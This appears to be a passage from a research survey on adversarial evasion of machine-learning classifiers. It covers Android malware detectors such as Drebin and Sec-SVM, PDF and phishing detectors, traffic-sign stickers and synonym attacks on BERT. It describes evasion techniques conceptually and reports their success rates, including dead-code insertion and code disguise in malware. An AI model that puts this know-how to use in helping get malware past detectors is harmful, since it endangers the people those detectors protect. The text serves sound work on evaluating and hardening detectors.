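One theorem gives a necessary condition. A valid file can evade the detector only if some allowed change to the feature list does:

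$$\exists\, x' \in F(x):\ g(\varphi(x')) < 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists\, \delta \in \Omega:\ g(\varphi(x)+\delta) < 0.$$

The proof starts with a valid file that evades the detector. Subtracting the original file's features from this file's features gives a change, side effects included, that fools the detector. If $\Omega$ contains this change, a search of $\Omega$ could find it.

That last step works only if $\Omega$ contains every change that a valid file can produce:

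$$\{\,\varphi(x') - \varphi(x) : x' \in F(x)\,\} \subseteq \Omega.$$

Pierazzi and colleagues make sure of this by deriving $\Omega$ from the constraints on real files. Testers who choose $\Omega$ for convenience lose the guarantee. Suppose the program that scores 1.2 lacks some components that count as signs of a harmless app, and the two strongest have weights of −0.5 each. A tester who allows two changed features can lower the score only to 0.2 and concludes that no attack exists. But an attacker might insert one piece of code that switches on six features with a total weight of −1.6, lowering the score to −0.4. One of the earlier Android attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues discuss carried this risk, because it allowed only 20 changed features.

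With a wide enough $\Omega$, the theorem lets a tester rule out some attacks without building any files. For a detector like Drebin, the tester can take the app's score and add the weight of every feature with a negative weight that the app lacks. If the total is still above 0, no attack that only adds components can work.

The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if some $\delta$ in $\Omega$ fools the detector and a valid sequence of edits can produce every change in $\Omega$ exactly:

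$$\forall\, \delta \in \Omega\ \ \exists\, T:\ \ T(x) \in F(x) \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(T(x)) = \varphi(x) + \delta.$$

An attacker who uploads an image file can meet this condition because they can set each pixel separately, but one who edits a program usually can't because the edits have side effects. The condition is also stronger than necessary, since the attacker needs to produce only one change that evades detection.

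Pierazzi and colleagues add that if the condition holds for some of the features, the attacker can search among those alone. Permissions seem to qualify because an Android app lists them in its manifest, a file that describes what the app contains and what it may do, and adding a line there doesn't affect the code. Scano and colleagues treat such additions as safe for this reason. But Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender can easily detect and remove permissions that nothing in the app uses. If the defender does so, the edited app still works, but the edit fails the preprocessing constraint, so the attacker can no longer search among permissions alone.

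### Edits that leave the function alone

The table shows some common types of edit from *DroidBreaker* and from the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compare. The last column lists ways a defender might notice or undo these edits.

| Edit | Why the file should still work | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bytes at the end of a Windows program | The program's own code doesn't change | A defender can strip redundant bytes |
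| Extra system calls in a Windows program | The original calls and their results stay the same | A defender can filter out calls that do no real task |
| Extra entries in an Android manifest | Nothing new runs | Nothing in the app uses the new entries |
| Extra code in an Android app | The code never runs | Analysis may show that it can't run |
| Renamed, rerouted or encrypted parts of an Android app | The app does the same things by another route | A mistake breaks the app, and disguised code can look suspicious |
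| Added or removed parts of a PDF | No guarantee, so the attacker has to test each file | The evasion may depend on a feature that a defender can easily drop |

Adding extra bytes to a program comes closest to the freedom that attackers have with images. Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2018) did this against MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes, and chose the values of the added bytes by following the network's gradient. Each added byte is itself an input to the network, so the edit has no side effects. The same bytes would not affect a detector that records which system calls a program makes while running. Against that kind of detector, Rosenberg and colleagues added calls that had no effect on the program. Pierazzi and colleagues think a defender could catch these calls too, partly because the method of inserting them resembles one that malware writers already use.

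An edit can also preserve a program's function without helping the malware evade detection. For example, replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one can disguise who wrote a program, but it doesn't help against a malware detector based on what the program does.

Most of the edits in the table only add to the file. The attacker can often argue in advance that a file with such additions will still work, without running every candidate. But adding can't switch off a feature that makes the file look malicious. A defender can exploit this with a monotonic detector, in which extra features can never lower the score, much like the spam classifiers with non-negative weights. This stops the attacker from hiding malware behind harmless additions, but it makes detection less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and an average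 loss of 13 percent in detection rate.

EvadeML, an attack that Xu, Qi and Evans presented in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), both adds and deletes elements of a PDF file. These elements, such as pages, fonts and scripts, form a tree. EvadeML uses genetic programming, which starts from many randomly altered versions of a malicious file, keeps the more promising ones, alters those again, and repeats. The attacker does not need to know the detector's features or weights. Xu and colleagues used the method against two PDF detectors, PDFrate and Hidost.

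Deleting part of a PDF may disable the attack it carries, so Xu and colleagues opened the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a file does, and checked whether the malicious network activity still occurred. This check makes the search much slower than an add-only attack, and it guarantees that the malware still works only if the sandbox test is reliable. But the search can find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. It showed that the presence of font objects strongly influenced the verdict, although fonts have nothing to do with whether a PDF is malicious.

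Pierazzi and colleagues consider this kind of evasion weaker than one that doesn't depend on such a feature, because the defender will probably remove the feature in the next version. This ranking makes sense for someone who wants to know how a detector will hold up over several years. But for someone who already relies on the detector, a file that gets past it today is a problem whatever the reason.

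### Evading two Android detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They used two-thirds of the apps for training. The two detectors were Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that caps the weight of each feature. Because the classification then can't depend on only a few features, an attacker has to change more of them.

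The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, Drebin caught 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the cap and partly to a training method that worked less well. For each detector, they attacked only the apps it had caught.

The attacker in this study knows the detector's weights. The attack inserts pieces of code from harmless apps into the malicious app, choosing pieces that contain a component the detector associates with harmless software. To estimate the side effects, the researchers put each piece into an almost empty app and recorded which features appeared. They discarded pieces that looked malicious overall and avoided pieces that would add more than one new permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous. They placed each inserted piece behind a condition that is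 always false, so the new code never runs, but automatic analysis has difficulty proving that it can't.

The software failed to produce some of the apps, but every app it did produce evaded the detector. The low-confidence version of the attack only had to bring the detector's score below 0, while the high-confidence version had to bring it to a level typical of harmless apps.

| Detector and version of the attack | Apps produced without tool errors | Evasion among those |
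|---|---|---|
| Drebin, low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin, high confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

If failing to produce an app counts as a failed attack, the success rates are the percentages in the middle column. For example, the high-confidence attack got about 3,010 of the 4,108 apps past Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues leave these failures out because they came from bugs in the code-analysis tool rather than a flaw in the attack's design. There is a case for this, because a determined criminal could fix the bugs, so they give a detector no lasting protection.

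Still, the failures don't seem random, because they became more common with the hardened detector and with the more ambitious target, both of which require inserting more code. The missing apps may therefore include many of the harder cases, and nobody knows how many would have evaded the detector with a better tool. Leaving them out also makes the two detectors look equally weak, when this software got 80.4 percent of apps past the hardened detector and 89.5 percent past the other.

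Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 33 minutes. In the extended version, Cortellazzi and colleagues use about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, again evade both detectors, and examine whether adversarial training helps.

Sec-SVM's designers measured its strength by the number of features an attacker must change. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this overestimates its robustness. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading Drebin, but the apps that evaded each detector were similar in size and structure, and most stayed within the range of ordinary harmless apps. One inserted piece of code can switch on many features at once, so the attacker's effort doesn't grow in proportion to the number of features changed.

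The argument is convincing for an attack that inserts large pieces of code. The cap on weights still seems to have helped, since the attack failed more often against the hardened detector. The argument may not hold for an attacker who can change one feature at a time, because the number of features changed might be a reasonable measure of that attacker's effort.

### Rerunning the attack in 2026

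Scano and colleagues ran the published code for this attack on 100 malicious apps that Drebin caught and 100 that Sec-SVM caught. The code built only four apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. The four apps installed but did not run. Scano and colleagues traced the failed builds to a conflict between the always-false conditions and the tool that inserts code into the apps. A tester who used the published code and counted the four apps as evasions would have estimated robust accuracy on these apps at 96 percent for Drebin and 100 percent for Sec-SVM.

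After that fault was repaired, every attack evaded its detector. Scano and colleagues then checked a sample of 100 altered apps. All 100 installed, but none of the 50 they ran worked, because Android rejected some of the supporting code. After a second repair, all 50 ran. When their activity was compared with that of the original apps, 32 behaved the same, according to the table of results (the text gives 38). Even code that never runs can apparently disrupt an app, and Scano and colleagues suspect that the conditions that keep that code from running are the cause.

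This doesn't prove that the apps in the original study were broken. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the apps on an emulator, a simulated phone, while Scano and colleagues used a real one. Differences in software may explain some of the failures. Scano and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, although they did repair it. But the original check was meant to show only that the apps would start, so the claim that the apps kept their malicious behaviour depended mainly on the argument that inserted code can't change anything if it never runs.

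The rerun also shows that an attacker can badly underestimate side effects. The attack was estimated to require an average of 5.0 feature changes for Drebin and 13.3 for Sec-SVM, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 and 26.6 features. The estimates included the side effects of each inserted piece, but not those of the additional code that the tool imported to support it.

DroidBreaker, the new attack, makes much smaller edits. Some add a single component, such as a web address or a manifest entry, and others disguise a component that is already there. The table compares DroidBreaker with the repaired version of the older attack.

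| Average result | Older attack, repaired | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed to evade Drebin | 20.7 | 1.0 |
| Features changed to evade Sec-SVM | 26.6 | 6.2 |
| Components changed in the app | 913.5 | 8.6 |
| Growth in file size | 23.87% | 0.17% |
| Apps with the same behaviour, of 50 | 32 | 46 |

Two of the four apps on which DroidBreaker failed also broke when Scano and colleagues unpacked and rebuilt them without any changes. With the other two, the monitoring software couldn't follow everything the app did.

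These results qualify the earlier argument about Sec-SVM. When each edit changes little besides its target, the number of changed features gives the tester some information, and the hardened detector requires about six times as many changes as the ordinary one. However, a program that makes edits automatically can make six small ones with little difficulty.

Small edits also make side effects easier to predict. Let $t$ be a list with a 1 for each edit that the attacker applies and a 0 for each one left out. Scano and colleagues write

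$$\varphi(T(x)) = \varphi(x) + \Pi(E\,t),$$

where the table of numbers $E$ has a 1 if an edit adds a feature, a −1 if it removes the feature and a 0 if it does neither. The function $\Pi$ keeps the result valid, so that a feature added twice still counts as 1. Suppose three features have weights of −0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. One edit adds the first feature and lowers the score by 0.5. Another hides the second feature, which ought to lower the score by 0.8, but it also adds the third and so achieves nothing. An attacker who looked only at the weights would choose the useless edit, while one who multiplies the weights by $E$ sees the net effect of both.

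Pierazzi and colleagues argued that nobody can feasibly calculate side effects in advance for programs in general. Scano and colleagues show that for Drebin, matching component names to feature names is enough to do this, though they don't claim that it works for every detector. Where the attacker can't see the features, DroidBreaker uses a genetic search instead. Unlike EvadeML, it searches only among edits that have already passed a check that the app can be rebuilt with them.

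In that setting, Scano and colleagues allowed 40 test submissions per app and compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack that inserts larger pieces of code. On apps from 2018, DroidBreaker's success rates against four detectors were 94 to 100 percent, and AdvDroidZero's were 70 to 93 percent. On apps from 2020 to 2022, DroidBreaker's success rates against three detectors were 85 to 96 percent, and AdvDroidZero's were 30 to 33 percent.

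AdvDroidZero falls much further behind DroidBreaker when the apps must keep their behaviour. Its success rate against Drebin on the 2018 apps drops from 84 to 48 percent, while DroidBreaker's drops from 94 to 86 percent. Scano and colleagues estimated the lower figures by multiplying each success rate by the share of apps that passed the behaviour test in a sample of 50. This assumes that apps that evade a detector are as likely to work as any others.

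The researchers also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27 percent of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13 percent flagged the altered ones. As a control, they gave the original apps a new digital signature and changed nothing else, which reduced the figure to 22 percent. So some of the drop came from scanners that recognise exact copies of known files.

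DroidBreaker would nevertheless have trouble meeting two of the constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues proposed. It adds calls and web addresses that nothing else in the app uses, and they criticise earlier attacks for such additions because they are easy to recognise. It also disguises existing code, which they avoided because antivirus companies often treat disguised code as a sign of malware. An app can thus behave exactly as before and still look suspicious to an analyst. The VirusTotal results suggest that many commercial scanners did not react to these traces strongly enough to flag the apps.

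## Letting the behaviour of real attackers set the limits

A defender learns very little from an altered app that runs and evades the detector if no criminal would bother to make it. Some researchers therefore want testers to find out what the attackers of a particular system want and can do, and then allow the changes those attackers would make. Gilmer and colleagues argued for this in 2018 after looking at more than fifty papers on defending classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker started from a randomly chosen input and could change it only by a limited amount. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker would have to follow those rules.

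### Three attackers and their rules

Gilmer and colleagues treat a robustness test as a game and ask researchers to write down its rules. The rules should state what the attacker wants and knows, whether they must start from a given object, what they may do to it, and who must not become suspicious. Who moves first also matters, because a designer who has already seen an attack can train the classifier on it. The table applies some of these rules to three attackers.

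| | Spammer | Malware author | Someone defacing a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver an advert | Run harmful code | Make a car drive through a junction |
| Starting point | Any message, including a new one | Any program, including a new one | Usually the sign at that junction |
| What has to survive | The offer | The harmful function | Nothing |
| Need for concealment | Readers must still be willing to respond | Usually small, since people rarely inspect the file | Useful but not essential |

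A spammer who can write a new message has no original $x$ to stay close to. The feasibility set is then simply

$$F = \{\,x' : x' \text{ delivers the advert}\,\},$$

and the perturbation plays no part in it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spam sent as a picture, which the spammer composes from scratch to get past the filter. They also find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to altering a randomly chosen malicious file. The Android attacks described earlier all start from an existing malicious app, though that seems a reasonable assumption for a criminal who already has malware that works.

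Papers on image classifiers often use the example of a stop sign, usually altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind. A subtle alteration can still be useful to an attacker because it may last longer. Other drivers would notice a sign lying on the ground and someone would put it back up, whereas a small sticker might stay for months.

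Gilmer and colleagues propose five kinds of permitted input instead of a single limit on size. The first and strictest allows only changes that a person could not detect. The second allows any change that preserves the particular content, as with the illegal boxing stream. The third requires only that the input look ordinary, and the fourth only that it carry a certain kind of content, such as an advert. The fifth sets no limits, as when a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The strictest kind is closest to the norm ball, and it is the only one for which they found no convincing example.

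They also tested a defended digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues under the rule that the digit must stay readable. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, robust accuracy fell to 0 percent. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the classifier.

### When a defence is worth its cost

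An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The best defended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list is 93.6 percent accurate on unattacked images, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. If errors are independent, an attacker who submits 20 different photographs has a 73 percent chance ($1 - 0.936^{20}$) of fooling the defended model at least once, compared with about 10 percent for the ordinary model.

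The defended model is therefore worth using only if enough attackers use the attack it was built for. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from such attackers, and suppose the ordinary model gets all of those inputs wrong. The defended model, with its robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, is right more often overall if

$$75.28\,p + 93.6\,(1-p) > 99.5\,(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be above 7.3 percent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an older defence, with a threshold of 7.1 percent.

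This treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of the argument. He thinks the number of errors a classifier makes usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it at will and use it against other models. A burglar, for example, needs only one disguise that reliably fools the camera. Goodfellow also thinks it is unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is.

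### What phishers did to their pages

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from hypothetical cases. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the records of a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to collect passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to analyse screenshots and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these screenshots before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the classifiers. The rest were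 unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a company having a new logo.

The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Sixteen pages had no company name and 13 had no logo. Many pages combined several tricks. Most of these changes are large and easy to see, so they would fall outside the usual norm ball. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers probably did not use gradients, since simpler methods worked.

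A phishing page works only if it also convinces the victim. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) used the same collection in a study with 126 participants. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. A page can therefore confuse the detector and still fail as an attack.

The phishing study is good evidence that attackers use these tricks, but much weaker evidence that they don't use others. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a page, short of asking the attacker. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker who searches for the lowest possible score, as Biggio and colleagues recommend, would aim for a page that the detector confidently passes, and the analysts would never have seen that page.

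The study also does not show how often phishing gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues report only that the detector was uncertain about 9,174 inputs, although the user study describes over 9,000 sites as having evaded it. The 100 suspicious pages are 2.2 percent of the uncertain cases they reviewed, so this figure is not an evasion rate for phishing in general.

### Gradients and the feasibility set

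Attacks found with gradients could be realistic even if no attacker ever computed a gradient, because gradients only help find the changes and don't affect which ones are feasible.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about its own gradient-based attack. An attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy, though less efficiently, by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. That argument is reasonable if the attacker can make enough attempts, but someone limited to a few dozen may succeed far less often than the rate measured with gradients.

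Network intrusion detectors are hard to attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see their gradients, that they were not designed for outsiders to query, and that their features constrain one another too tightly. In the paper's view, the most practical attacks are simple changes that an intruder makes without any feedback. It also repeats the observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. This lack of evidence is less informative than it sounds, because an intruder who did use gradients would have little reason to tell anyone.

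### Obstacles around the classifier

A deployed classifier is usually only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe how Facebook deals with spam. The system first looks for signs that a program rather than a person is using the site. It then checks whether the account is fake, stolen or behaving like a spammer's, for instance by acting unusually fast. Only the last layer examines prohibited content such as nudity or hate speech, where the neural networks that researchers usually attack are most useful.

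A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. The same post may get different responses at different times, because the system can remove it, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human or wait. This makes it much harder to learn from test messages, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, and sending thousands of them looks automated. The description explains why an attack might fail but gives no figures for how much spam gets through.

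Cloud services that label images are easier to query, but published results may still exaggerate the danger. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper's own attacks on commercial services were less effective, and it attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

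Few researchers had run such tests. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 percent used image data and only 5 percent considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included an experiment on a real system.

### Evasion contests

Field records leave out the attacks that nobody noticed, whereas the organisers of a contest can check every entry. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which Gao and Samtani describe as an annual event for studying attacks in realistic settings, included a phishing contest in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They could see each detector's estimated probability that a page was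 phishing, and had to get it below 0.1.

Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams succeeded with all ten pages against all seven detectors. The organisers ranked tied teams by how few queries they had sent to the detectors.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
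| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who edited the pages with a great deal of expert knowledge and finished on the last day. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. These dates are only a rough guide to effort, because nobody recorded the hours each team worked and the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. The fourth team seems to have automated its attack, which probably took more queries and less human effort. A criminal who can send queries freely might therefore prefer the fourth team's attack.

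The scoring also led the winners to drop their plan to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, once they saw how few queries the leading team had used. In another contest, on malware, Apruzzese and colleagues found that experts could easily fool even detectors whose designers had prepared for evasion. These contests show what skilled people can do with feedback from the detector, but not how many criminals have that skill or would need it.

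### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Results from tests on commercial cars are similarly mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks would work on a wider range of cars.

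Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from brands that sell well in the US. One could recognise only stop signs, two only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one both. They chose three published attacks that use stickers to keep a car from recognising a sign. Since a real attacker would not know the car's software, they designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On research models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

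This gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and type of sign. The researchers tested each three times, driving at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time, and in 28 of the 30 combinations they also recognised the altered signs every time. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original teams tried their attacks on unfamiliar research models.

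Wang and colleagues think that one reason may be the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are $n$ such moments, and the stickers work at moment $i$ with an independent probability $p_i$, the chance of hiding the sign is

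$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Stickers with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each of ten moments would hide it at all ten on only 35 percent of approaches. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one mistake, so a 20 percent chance at each of ten moments would be enough to succeed 89 percent of the time. Real moments are not independent, but these figures show why an average over video frames can be misleading. Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, and some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

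Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The only car that the stickers fooled was one of the three with a memory, and the car without one resisted the stickers in all six of its tests. The slow driving may also have helped by giving the cars more chances to recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than five seconds at 25 mph.

Someone trying to fool passing cars in general would have done badly with these attacks, but someone who owned the vulnerable model and could practise on it might have done very well, so the average of 6.67 percent describes neither attacker.

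### Attackers who have not yet needed to do more

Researchers who study worst cases can fairly reply to this evidence that a defence must withstand possible future attacks as well as existing ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this argument and reports ways around seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which a leading conference had accepted that year. Several had appeared strong because they interfered with the usual method of searching for attacks, even though attacks existed.

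A criminal's behaviour can be just as misleading, because an attacker normally uses the easiest method that works. A spammer who can get past the six-word filter by adding office words has no reason to misspell "pills" until adding words stops working, so someone who studied only the first campaign would never see a misspelling. The phishers' blurred and cropped images fit this pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades, so they may never have needed anything more elaborate.

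Missing cases can distort the record further. Suppose criminals make 100 crude evasions and 100 subtle ones, and defenders notice half of the crude ones but only one of the subtle ones. The record would then contain 50 crude attacks and one subtle one, so subtle attacks would look very rare even though they were just as common. Nobody knows the real proportions, because evasions that go unnoticed can't be counted.

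A small norm ball isn't a worst case either, because it leaves out the blurred logos and missing company names that phishers already use. A tester worried about future attackers should start from everything those attackers could do without defeating their own purpose, which is usually a much larger set. Any realistic $F$ has to include at least the attacks already observed.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it reasonable for companies to deal with common attacks first. They reproduce a 2022 Twitter exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should give priority to these attacks when so many others already got through. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio replied that research on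 such attacks exposes blind spots in detectors and makes attacks more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about criminals who attack on a large scale, while many researchers assume an attacker who tries to be subtle.

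## Whether invalid attacks make classifiers look weaker or stronger than they are

Testers rarely search the same set of changes that a real attacker would choose from. They may include changes that are useless to an attacker, such as removing the product's name from an advert, which can make a classifier look weaker than it is. They may also leave out changes that a spammer would readily make, which can make the classifier look stronger than it is. Critics of unrealistic attacks tend to focus on one of these errors, but many tests contain both.

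### Three sources of error

Let $R(x)$ be the set of realistic changed versions of an input $x$, and $S(x)$ the set that the tester searches. Suppose for now that the search finds an evasion in $S(x)$ whenever there is one. Let $A(R)$ and $A(S)$ be the robust accuracy under each set, meaning the share of inputs for which that set contains no evasion.

If $S(x)$ contains all of $R(x)$ for every input, the tested set includes every realistic evasion, so $A(S) \le A(R)$ and the measured robust accuracy is a lower bound on the realistic one. If $S(x)$ instead lies inside $R(x)$ for every input, then $A(S) \ge A(R)$, and the measured accuracy may be too high.

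Usually neither set contains the other. Let $f$ be the share of inputs with an evasion in $S$ but none in $R$ (false alarms), and $m$ the share with an evasion in $R$ but none in $S$ (missed attacks). Inputs on which the two sets agree don't affect the difference, so

$$A(S) - A(R) = m - f.$$

Most norm budgets add to both $m$ and $f$. A ball around a malicious PDF's features can include impossible files, such as ones with an extra object but fewer bytes, and leave out files that an attacker could make by adding a lot of harmless padding. Image perturbations that change the correct label also add to $f$. In the malware tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the unrealistic attacks stayed considerably closer to the original programs than the realistic ones, so a test that used only the unrealistic attacks may have missed many changes that a working attack makes. Without estimates of $m$ and $f$,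 nobody can tell whether a norm budget makes a classifier look weaker or stronger than it is.

Real searches also miss things. If $u$ is the share of inputs for which $S$ contains an evasion that the search fails to find, the measured robust accuracy is

$$M = A(R) + m + u - f.$$

Even a set that contains every realistic change gives a guaranteed lower bound only if the search is exhaustive. A mathematical proof that covers all of $S$ also avoids missed evasions, but it does not affect $m$ or $f$.

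Suppose realistic evasions exist for 40 of 100 inputs, so the true robust accuracy is 60 percent. The changes the tester allows exclude the evasions for 15 of those 40 inputs but include impossible evasions for 25 other inputs, so the search could find evasions for 50 inputs. It misses 10 of these, and the tester records 60 percent. This figure is correct only because the errors cancel. If the tester improved only the search so that it found all 50, the recorded accuracy would fall to 50 percent, which is too low.

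The sets can even give the same result for every input while having no evasions in common. In the six-word spam example, the budget of two changes gave the correct robust accuracy of 0 percent, but the only evasions it allowed were adverts useless to the spammer. Discarding these adverts would have made the figure wrong, because the advert that would have worked for the spammer was outside the tested set.

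### One model, three attacks

The effect of a weak search is easiest to see when several attacks search the same set. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked a phishing-page detector built with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each attack could change every feature, up to a set limit. They measured the detector's accuracy at ten limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the results into a robustness index, where 1 would mean no errors at any limit.

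The model was 98.1 percent accurate on unaltered pages. Its index was 0.980 under the ZOO attack, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. A tester who ran only ZOO would have concluded that attacks hardly affect the model.

ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. But a decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so most of these small changes have no effect and ZOO moves more or less at random. Giving it more queries didn't help. Square Attack, which tries larger random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, needed only 150 queries. Over five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged 0.575, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Both were allowed the same changes, so the gap comes from how they search.

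None of these attacks enforces dependencies between features. In network records, for example, they can produce byte and packet counts that no real connection could have. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge this and conclude that their robustness values are "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty".

That doesn't follow. Impossible records add to $f$, which lowers the measured robustness. If this were the only error, the values would be lower bounds on robustness to realistic attacks. The researchers may have meant this, as the word "conservative" suggests. Weak searches do push the values up, and Rajhans and Khawarey expect that more computing power would reduce them. But that makes the values upper bounds on robustness to all the changes in their set, including the impossible ones.

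The limit of 0.3 standard deviations also excludes realistic changes. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the attack can move it by at most 0.15, but a real page can only switch it between 0 and 1. The researchers describe all 48 phishing features as having two or three values, although they later say that some have a wide range. If the first description is right, the only real page within the limit is the unaltered one, and every new evasion that the attacks found is impossible. The index of 0.362 would then be neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to real phishers.

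### Synonym attacks with stricter limits

Much of the success rate of an attack on text can depend on lenient constraints. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the possible constraints on altered text into four types.

- Semantics: the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the change introduces no grammatical errors.
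- Overlap: the new text shares most of its characters or words with the original.
- Non-suspicion: a reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text. A Shakespeare sonnet with "gonna" in it would fail.

Which of these apply depends on the attacker. An illegal copy of a book, like the illegal boxing stream, need not look unaltered.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's outputs and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's. People could tell TextFooler's film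 reviews from genuine ones 69.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler that searches for changes in the same way. TextFooler represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, and it allows a change only if the lists before and after are similar enough. The stricter version raises the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of 0.98 between the original and changed sentences, and rejects any change that makes the grammar checker report a new error. The researchers used both versions to attack BERT, a language model they had trained further for each task. In the first three rows of the table, BERT labels reviews as positive or negative. In the last two, it judges how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the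 first.

| Text | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
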